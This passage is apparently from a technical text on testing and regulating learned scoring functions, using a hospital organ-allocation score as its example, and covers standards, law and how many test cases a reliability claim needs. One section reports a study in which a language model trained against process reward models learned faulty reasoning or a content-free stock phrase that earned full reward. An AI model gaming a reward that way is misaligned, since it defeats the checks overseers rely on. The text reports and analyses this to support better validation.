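These figures alone don't prove that doctors changed their treatment. The new tiers send more hearts to patients on temporary support, so the share would have risen even if care had stayed the same. James and Smith cite better evidence from a study of candidates when they first joined the list. Hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps or heart-lung machines and fewer on drugs alone, and the patients' other characteristics didn't fully account for their new tiers. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic, or congenital cardiomyopathies* found that most patients with these conditions joined the list in tier 4 but tended to be in tier 2 at the time of transplant. They seemed to move up through balloon pumps rather than through the exceptions that the rules provide for their diseases, despite earlier concerns that such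 treatments don't generally help them.

The motives remain disputed, and a doctor may sincerely believe that a pump is the best treatment. The overall results were fairly good. The median wait before a transplant fell from 242 to 78 days, partly because more donor hearts became available. Among high-urgency patients who were not on a heart-lung machine, *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found fewer deaths and deteriorations on the waiting list and similar survival after three years. But these averages can't show whether a patient who received a pump to gain priority displaced someone sicker.

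Adaptation to a score can make its learned weights wrong even if the statistics behind them were sound. Suppose patients with a balloon pump had a 30 percent risk of dying within three months without a transplant, and a score assigns urgency points based on that risk. If the use of pumps triples and the additional patients have a risk of only 12 percent, the average risk falls to 18 percent. Every patient with a pump still receives the points for a 30 percent risk. A test on records from before the change would not reveal this error.

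To look for such weaknesses before release, the team should ask who controls each criterion, how much they could alter it without any change in the patient's health, and how many points this would add. In the invented example, referring P a year earlier adds 0.1 to P's waiting time and 0.02 to the score, enough for P to beat Q by 0.59 to 0.58. The team can then audit easily altered criteria or replace them with measurements. The 2018 heart rules partly did this by requiring specific blood pressure and heart output readings for some tiers. But James and Smith note that there are no standard criteria for starting the treatments on which priority depends.

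### Training a model against the score

Language models can adapt to a score much faster than doctors, because training consists of repeatedly adjusting a model to score higher. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects *process reward models*, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. They first reworded correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems without changing the reasoning. The average changes in score were 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who ran only this invariance test would have had little reason to worry.

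They then trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a US school mathematics contest, using a process reward model's scores as the only reward. They did this with two reward models and compared the reward with the share of correct answers.

| Reward model | Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3 to 4 percent |
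| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0 percent |

Training with the Skywork reward model produced elaborate but faulty reasoning. Training with the Qwen reward model produced a stock phrase that contained no mathematics, and so no errors to penalise. Ordinary training exposed the weakness in both cases, without anyone trying to deceive the reward models.

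To see how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's answers to a later year's problems. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for (0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43 percent of the gain. The other 57 percent remained after rewording, but it can't be counted as better reasoning because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

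The experiment used a contest that is very hard for a model of this size, so the model had little chance to earn rewards honestly. A stronger model might have improved in both reward and accuracy. Only Qwen went through both the rewording test and the training, because the rewording test used a larger version of Skywork. Still, Qwen passed the rewording test almost perfectly and failed completely under training.

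A directional test did give some warning. When the researchers removed the question and left only the solution, Qwen's scores fell by only 0.07 on average, even though a solution can hardly be judged without its question. Such tests take little effort and are worth running first, but they cover only the faults a tester thinks of. A developer who plans to train on a reward model should therefore also do a trial run with a small model and track an independent measure of quality, such as verified answers or fresh human judgements. If the reward keeps rising after that measure has stopped improving, the reward model is unfit for training at that intensity, however accurate it was on ordinary answers.

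## What standards and regulators require

After running these tests, a team still has to decide which results are good enough and who needs to see them. Existing rules take three forms. Some limit how often a system may fail, some prescribe how a team must develop and check it, and others require the provider to declare the system's performance but set no minimum.

### Failure-rate limits in IEC 61508

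IEC 61508 is an international standard for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when needed. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) sets out its general requirements, which cover systems such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. A company that claims compliance must follow the first four of the standard's seven parts.

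Engineers analyse the risk, decide how much of it is acceptable and give each safety function one of four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) compares the level to the snow load a roof must bear, which depends on where the house stands. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the permitted failure rates.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the hourly rate |
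|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The first column of rates applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly rates apply to those that act more often or continuously. Suppose a reactor would burst once in ten years without protection, and its owner accepts one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one of every 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, so it must meet SIL 2.

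Using the wrong column can make a system look far safer than it is. In the stress test on patients J and K, errors in J's record sent the organ to the wrong patient with a probability of 0.0000317, which falls in the SIL 4 band for a single demand. But a national service that makes 10,000 such decisions a year has to use the hourly rates, and its rate is

0.0000317 · 10,000 / 8,760 ≈ 0.000036 per hour

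This is more than three times the highest rate permitted at SIL 1.

IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But Lundteigen notes that authorities can keep a product off the market if its maker can't show that it is safe, so in practice many companies have little choice.

The standard applies to a learned weight function only if the function helps keep equipment in a safe state. It would cover weights that combine sensor readings to decide when a machine must stop, but not a score that ranks patients for an organ transplant, because the score controls no equipment. The score also has no safe state to fall back on, since withholding the organ from all of them would harm the patients.

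### Why the standard sets no failure rate for software

IEC 61508 separates two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure* comes from physical wear and happens at an unpredictable time. A *systematic failure* has a definite cause and recurs until someone changes the design, the process or the documentation. Software failures are systematic. A wrong formula gives a wrong answer whenever a triggering input arrives. Installing a second copy as a backup doesn't help, because it fails on the same input.

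Schäbe (2025) points out in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that systematic failures can still occur at random times because their environmental triggers occur at random. A team could therefore count the failures and calculate a rate, but the rate may not hold under new conditions. In Schäbe's example, equipment that can't withstand high voltage from a railway's power supply would fail at once beside the track, however reliable it had been in the laboratory.

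Weight functions have the same problem. When the hospital became a specialist centre, its error rate more than doubled even though the weights stayed the same. At the stricter levels, measuring the rate would also take too many test cases to be practical.

The standard therefore prescribes software development methods, including a written specification, reviews, tests and controlled changes, and makes them stricter at higher levels. According to Schäbe, these measures are meant to make systematic failures so rare that they can be ignored in comparison with random ones.

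His account also shows a weakness in this approach. Groups of experts compiled the measures from experience, and their lists differ between industries. For example, IEC 61508 requires a burn-in test at SIL 3 and 4, which runs new hardware to expose early failures, but the main rail standards and the aviation hardware standard don't mention one. Compliance shows that a team followed accepted practice, but it is only indirect evidence that a system rarely fails. Schäbe limits his argument to hardware, but the objection seems at least as strong for software, because IEC 61508 has no measured software failure rate to compare with the methods.

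Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety functions. They considered software less transparent than electrical relays and easier to change by mistake, and feared that faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave industry an agreed way to use such controllers. Learned functions raise the same objections, and a new one is that they have no exact written specification of what they should do.

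### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds for AI

When ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469) in 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. The technical report addresses this gap by describing methods, but it imposes no requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

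The report divides AI technology into three classes:

- *Class I*: developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can establish the necessary safety properties.
- *Class III*: no known methods are enough.

It combines these classes with *usage levels*. The highest, A1, is for AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. Lower levels cover AI that only helps with diagnosis or development, and the lowest, D, covers AI isolated well enough that it can't affect safety.

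The class of the hospital's score is debatable. Existing standards are enough for the code, since anyone can check that it multiplies three numbers by three weights. The weights are harder to classify. According to the report, a model can meet safety requirements if it is transparent and sufficiently complete, as when it represents a well-understood scientific relationship. The score is transparent, but the data are compatible with trade-off rates of both 1.67 and 2.04, so Class II seems the better fit. A neural reward model would fall into Class II or III, as most deep learning models are likely to, according to the report.

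For Class II, the report starts from a hazard analysis and derives four criteria for the data:

1. Every safety-relevant scenario has corresponding data.
2. The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
3. The data for each of these situations are numerous and diverse enough.
4. The results stay stable when an input varies in ways that a person would regard as the same case.

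The first two criteria correspond to planning stress tests from a list of hazards, and the fourth is an invariance test. None of the four limits the trade-off rate, so a score could meet them all and still give urgency half the weight the committee intended.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text also explains why fixing one fault in a learned function can cause another. In ordinary software, engineers can usually add a safeguard for one risk and test it separately without disturbing the rest, but the effects of changing training data can't be isolated this way. If the hospital adds judgements about very urgent patients to correct an error, the refit can also change decisions about everyone else. The hospital should therefore repeat all its tests after each refit.

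The report, too, considers accuracy alone insufficient, because a single figure can hide the errors that matter for safety. It recommends keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by giving the testing to a separate team or organisation, and basing the size of the test set on the target failure rate. Anyone who relies on a simulator should first validate it against the real world, as Shin and colleagues did with their model of lung allocation.

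The report also recommends designing the whole system to tolerate failures of the AI component, rather than only improving that component. One option is a simple supervisor that overrides unsafe outputs. In the hospital, a short program could compare each decision with the committee's limits on the trade-off rate and refer any violation to a doctor. The report also suggests that an independent system verify the reward to guard against *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in an unintended way, as the model trained on mathematics problems did.

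### A successor with requirements

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, under the same title. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

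BSI, the British standards body, says experts from the AI committee and the functional safety committee are writing the series together. The examples in Part 3 apply to all types of AI, not only neural networks, unless the text says otherwise. Like the report, the specification will be voluntary, but it will let an auditor check a product against stated requirements instead of a list of options. It covers safety functions, so it wouldn't apply to the organ score.

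### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022) covers vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Most faults in a weight function are of this kind, since the software calculates the score correctly from the wrong weights. Under the standard, developers look for hazardous scenarios, including ones they didn't know about at the start, and reduce the risk from them. TR 5469 cites ISO 21448's advice on choosing test scenarios, which includes importance sampling.

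ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this standard and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to AI. It covers the requirements for an AI component, its data, its testing and the argument that it is safe enough. Both documents are voluntary. They would apply to learned weights that trade a car's speed against its distance from other road users, but not to weights used in hospitals or banks.

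### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several kinds of decision score count as high-risk:

- *Credit*: systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those for detecting fraud.
- *Triage*: systems that prioritise patients in emergency care, classify emergency calls or decide the order in which to send ambulances.
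- *Allocation*: systems with which public authorities judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care.
- *Medical devices*: AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs certification by an outside body.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the first three groups to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

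The Act doesn't mention organ allocation. Ranking patients who are already on the waiting list isn't obviously an assessment of their eligibility, and not every transplant is an emergency. The medical-device rule may therefore be the most likely way for an allocation score to count as high-risk. However, software that a hospital builds only for its own patients can be exempt from outside certification, so that rule may not apply either. Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt from the high-risk duties because they only prepare a human decision, but this exemption never covers systems that profile people. A score based on a patient's health would probably count as profiling.

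It is also uncertain whether a simple weighted sum counts as AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which excludes rules that people wrote entirely by hand. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression. But many credit scores are logistic regressions, and the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, so a provider would take a risk by relying on them to exclude a learned score.

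Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Another article requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance, but neither article sets a numerical value.

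A declared accuracy can therefore be correct and still mislead. Suppose the hospital's score agrees with a panel on 98 percent of easy pairs and 70 percent of close ones. The hospital can declare an accuracy of 92.4 percent if 80 percent of the test pairs are easy, but only 75.6 percent if 20 percent are easy. Reporting the mix of pairs, as the TRIPOD+AI checklist would encourage, lets a reader interpret either figure.

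To be robust under Article 15, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, which clearly include missing and mislabelled blood results. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later training. The article separately requires protection against unauthorised people who try to manipulate the system. It is less clear that this covers a doctor who chooses a treatment because it earns points, since the doctor is an authorised user.

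*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their first deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. Accuracy and robustness are in a separate draft. Without a published reference, each provider has to justify its own metrics and thresholds.

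### US bank guidance

For 15 years, US banks checked their models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter also replaces a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

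SR 26-2 is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates.

The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theory. Calculating a credit score from fitted weights takes only arithmetic, but fitting the weights relies on statistical theory, so a learned score would probably count as a model. A bank could still argue that a score with three weights isn't complex enough to count as one.

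Validation under SR 26-2 has three components:

- *Conceptual soundness*: reviewers examine the design, assumptions, choice of data and the developers' own tests.
- *Outcomes analysis*: they compare the model's outputs with what later happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs a model urgently, it can use the model before validating it, but it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should check a model more rigorously if it affects many customers or serves an important purpose.

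The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. It bases the quality of a review on its rigour rather than the bank's organisational structure, so it doesn't require a separate validation department. This spares smaller teams some bureaucracy but makes independence harder for an outsider to verify.

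The Federal Reserve says banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. The hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis model were in a similar position. The Federal Reserve also recommends assessing models together, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing, but it covers other AI models. A bank that fits a credit score by regression therefore has detailed guidance, while one that asks a language model to weigh loan applications has only a general reminder to choose suitable controls, even though the language model's weights are much harder to inspect. The OCC has announced that the regulators will ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

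Credit scores are also subject to binding rules such as Regulation B, which implements the US ban on discrimination in lending. The regulation allows a lender to use an applicant's age as a predictor in a scoring system only if the lender developed and validated the system by accepted statistical methods, revalidates it periodically, and does not count old age against the applicant.

### FDA rules on changing a medical device

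The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The maker normally has to file a new submission before making a significant change, which could mean a submission for each refit. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without filing again.

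FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025 recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another. The guidance isn't binding, but a significant change outside the authorised plan needs a new submission.

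Suppose a company sells the organ score with a trade-off rate of 1.67 between urgency and benefit, and its plan permits yearly refits as long as the rate stays between 1.5 and 2.0. The plan would rule out a refit that gives 2.04 but allow one that gives 1.9, even though 1.9 would already give the organ to P instead of Q if the rate between waiting time and benefit stayed the same. So the company should also limit the share of decisions that a refit may change.

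US law excludes some medical software from its definition of a device. One exclusion covers software that makes recommendations to doctors, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't need to rely mainly on the software. A score displayed with its three criteria and their weights might meet this condition. A neural network that outputs only a number would be unlikely to meet it, and a system that allocates organs without a doctor's review would not qualify.

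### Applying the rules to the hospital's score

Whether any of these rules bind the hospital depends on where it is, who built the score and how staff use it. The table also lists the evidence each set of rules would require, since the hospital can gather it even if no rule obliges it to.

| Rules | Would they bind the hospital's score? | File of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, TR 5469 and TS 22440 | No, because the score controls no equipment | A hazard analysis, a specification, and test results for each hazard |
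| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No, because they cover only vehicles | Scenarios in which the score works as designed but gives a harmful result |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from the relevant date, if the score is a high-risk system in the EU | Technical documentation, tests against thresholds set in advance, declared accuracy, and safeguards against errors |
| SR 26-2 | No, because it covers only banks and isn't binding | An independent review of the design, a comparison with outcomes, and a monitoring plan |
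| FDA rules | The maker, if the score counts as a medical device in the US | Evidence of performance and, for planned refits, a change control plan |

A single file could serve most of these purposes. It would contain the committee's rules, the source of the data, the held-out results with their margins of error, the paired-case and stress tests, and the name of the person who can stop the release. The hospital would then add the forms its regulator requires.

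The file would still leave several questions open. The rules don't specify whether the weights should be validated against a panel's judgements or patients' survival. They also don't set a minimum accuracy for cases on which the panel is inconsistent, or a procedure for patients whom equally good models rank differently.

These requirements also don't limit how far a trade-off rate may vary between refits, even when the variation changes who gets the organ, as in the bootstrap example. The hospital could document scores with rates of 1.67 and 2.04 equally well, declare the same accuracy for both, and satisfy the same reviewers.

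The committee therefore has to set the limit itself. On the scales used earlier, a rate of 1.78 makes ten percentage points of death risk worth about 21 months of life. To set a limit that decides between P and Q, the committee would have to judge whether that risk is worth more or less than 21 months, and no regulator or standards body has taken a position on that.

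## How many test cases a reliability claim needs

Once the committee has set its limits, the hospital can work out how many cases it must test to show that the score rarely breaks them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions and includes evidence. For the organ score, a complete claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 offers to adults at this hospital are failures. Defining failure is the hardest part, because nobody ever observes who should have received an organ.

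### What counts as a failure

*A breach of a stated requirement* is the easiest failure to count. A program can check every decision against the committee's written rules, but it can't detect failures that those rules don't cover. The committee's limits on the trade-off rate allow both 1.67 and 2.04, so choosing either P or Q would not count as a failure.

*Disagreement with an expert panel* also covers considerations that nobody has turned into a rule, but the panel's members are inconsistent. If a single member judges the decisions and gives her settled answer 86 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, even a perfect score would seem to fail on 14 percent of close pairs. The hospital could instead ask ten such members and count a failure only when at least nine reject the decision. If the members share a settled view and lapse independently, at least nine would wrongly reject a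 correct decision less than once in a million close pairs. But at least nine would reject a wrong decision only 58 percent of the time, so the hospital would miss many real failures.

*Later harm* is closest to what the hospital cares about, but measuring it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. If Q gets the organ and P dies, nobody can tell from the records whether P would have survived the operation or how long Q would have lived without it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem for a safety monitor in a driverless car. An assessor can often judge the monitor's decision to let the car continue by what happens next. But if the monitor brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct how the drive would have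 gone without braking. That reconstruction depends on a model and may not be definitive.

Under any definition, the hospital should record what kind of failure occurred. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show only four failures, and they find that records without this detail can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The hospital should also consider how severe each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an AI agent breaks a constraint separately from how much harm the breaches do, and they leave both out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The hospital could similarly set one limit for breaches that don't change any patient's treatment and a much stricter one for those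 that could kill a patient.

### The failure-free formula

Suppose the score fails on each case with probability p. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below p with confidence C, the tester needs enough cases to make this chance no greater than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and C = 95 percent, this gives 2.9957/0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 cases. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many cases. If the test allows one failure, the condition becomes

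(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure | Cases with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans for 2,995 cases, sees one failure and continues to 4,740. A score with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 can now pass at either point, so its chance of passing is 7.6 percent instead of 5 percent.

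The 95 percent means that a score whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Even a score with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a score would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000 or lower.

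The time needed to check the cases depends heavily on how failure is defined. A program can check 29,956 decisions for rule breaches in seconds. Ten panel members spending a minute each on every case would need about 5,000 hours in total. If failure means later harm, a service that makes 10,000 decisions a year needs three years to collect the cases and then more years to follow the patients.

### When the assumptions fail

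The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, that they follow the same distribution as cases in use, that the model doesn't change, and that the tester notices every failure.

*Related cases.* Suppose the 3,000 test cases come in 300 groups of ten, such as offers involving the same patients, and failures within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The earlier formula for panel members who each judge many pairs gives a factor of 1 + 9 · 0.2 = 2.8, so the cases carry roughly as much information as 3,000/2.8 ≈ 1,070 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.28 percent.

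The result follows from counting groups. If none of the 300 groups contains a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all groups contain one. With a correlation of 0.2, at most about 2.8 of the 10 cases in a failing group fail on average, which limits the failure rate per case to about 0.28 percent. If every case in a failing group failed, the limit would be 1 percent. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so they have to estimate it from earlier failures or assume a high value.

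Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A system's inputs may drift into a region that it handles badly and stay there, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and cause others. They show that assuming test results are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though not always. In some of their scenarios, a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. This is probably because a system with rare but large clusters of failures would also usually produce a run without failures, whereas isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

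Pan and colleagues studied California's records of how often driverless test cars left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019, and found more variation than independent events would produce. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice the expected amount. When the researchers assumed independence, Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, but once they allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

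A limit on the failure rate may not hold if the cases in use differ from those tested. Suppose 150 of 3,000 failure-free test cases involve a rare disease, and the hospital then becomes a specialist centre, raising the disease's share of cases from 5 to 40 percent. The 0.1 percent limit no longer holds. The 150 rare cases are too few to rule out a 2 percent failure rate on that disease. At 40 percent of all cases, the disease alone could then produce an overall failure rate of 0.8 percent, eight times the original limit.

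Refitting a model can introduce new faults. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that there is no limit on how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free cases therefore returns to zero whenever the hospital refits the weights.

*Unnoticed failures.* If the tester notices only a share d of failures, a test that seems to show a failure rate below p shows only that it is below p/d. For the ten-member panel, d is 0.58 on close pairs, so if the panel finds no failures in 2,995 such pairs, the test supports a limit of 0.17 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This correction works only if the panel misses failures at random. If all ten members share a mistaken belief, they will miss every failure that follows from it, however many cases they judge.

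### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Showing a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 demands, the lower end of the strictest safety integrity level, takes 299,572 failure-free cases. Some systems need far lower rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, a single computer would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

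Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell with each fix and extended it to the required level. They estimated that finding the 23rd fault, the last one that had to be fixed, would alone take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

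Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a long run without failures lets an observer predict. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of getting through a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Requiring at most one failure per billion hours isn't unreasonable, because by one calculation even that rate gives about a 10 percent chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

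The argument is weaker for the organ score than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can show very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly, as the score can. But someone must still decide whether each answer is right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that the limit is now how far the test equipment and the judge of correct answers can be trusted. They deny that they set one numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that a numerical claim is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all. The hospital could establish a low limit on breaches of a written rule, but establishing a limit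 of even one in 10,000 on disagreements with a panel would be expensive.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a developer needs

2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. After one death, the requirement is about 435 million. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Waymo had driven more than 20 million on public roads, about 7 percent of the requirement.

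Driverless fleets have since driven many more miles, but a total above 275 million would not by itself establish the reliability claim, because the miles come from many versions of the software and from a few cities whose roads differ from those on which the national death rate is based. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Developers and assessors have four main ways to supplement it, and each requires a further assumption.

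### Adding prior evidence

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior can strongly affect the conclusion when there are few or no failures. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious version, *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

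Zhao and colleagues use two main beliefs: an engineering goal ε, much stricter than the limit p that the developer wants to claim, and the probability θ that the system meets the goal. In the least favourable case, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise barely above p. After n cases without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

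The table gives the number of failure-free cases that brings this to 95 percent when the goal is 100 times stricter than the claim.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Organ decisions, for a limit of 0.001 | Miles, for the human death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755 | 69 million |
| 50% | 2,973 | 273 million |
| 10% | 5,191 | 476 million |
| No prior (the earlier formula) | 2,995 | 275 million |

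Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the test by three quarters, but a single death more than cancels the saving. A developer with 90 percent prior confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death to claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. If one death occurs, the developer needs 3.88 billion miles, about 21 times as many. Under the earlier formula, one death multiplies the required mileage by only 1.6. The increase is larger here because a system that met the goal might almost never fail, so a single failure is strong evidence that it missed the goal. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal.

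The method also lets an assessor reuse evidence from an older version. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the developer is 99 percent sure that a new version is no worse, the new version still needs about 19 million failure-free miles. If the developer is only 80 percent sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's 90 percent confidence in the goal applied only to the old version.

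The extra assumption is that the prior confidence is justified. A hospital could try to base it on the success of earlier scores built in the same way. Assuming no other prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90 percent confidence requires eight successes. But a success here means a score with a failure rate below one in 100,000, and each of the eight would need nearly 300,000 failure-free cases to show that. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical basis, a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

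### Simulating the cases

Testers can simulate as many cases as their computing power allows. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles, about 500 times the distance it had driven on roads. Rare-event methods reduce the number of simulated runs needed.

A reliability estimate from simulation is sound only if the simulator produces every important kind of failure about as often as it happens in use. Suppose the hospital's simulator omits a laboratory error that causes one wrong decision in 10,000. The error would not appear in ten million simulated decisions, and the hospital would need 29,956 real ones for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Simulated cases can bound the rate of only those failures that the simulator represents, so the hospital needs real cases to bound the rest.

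### Limiting what the weights can decide

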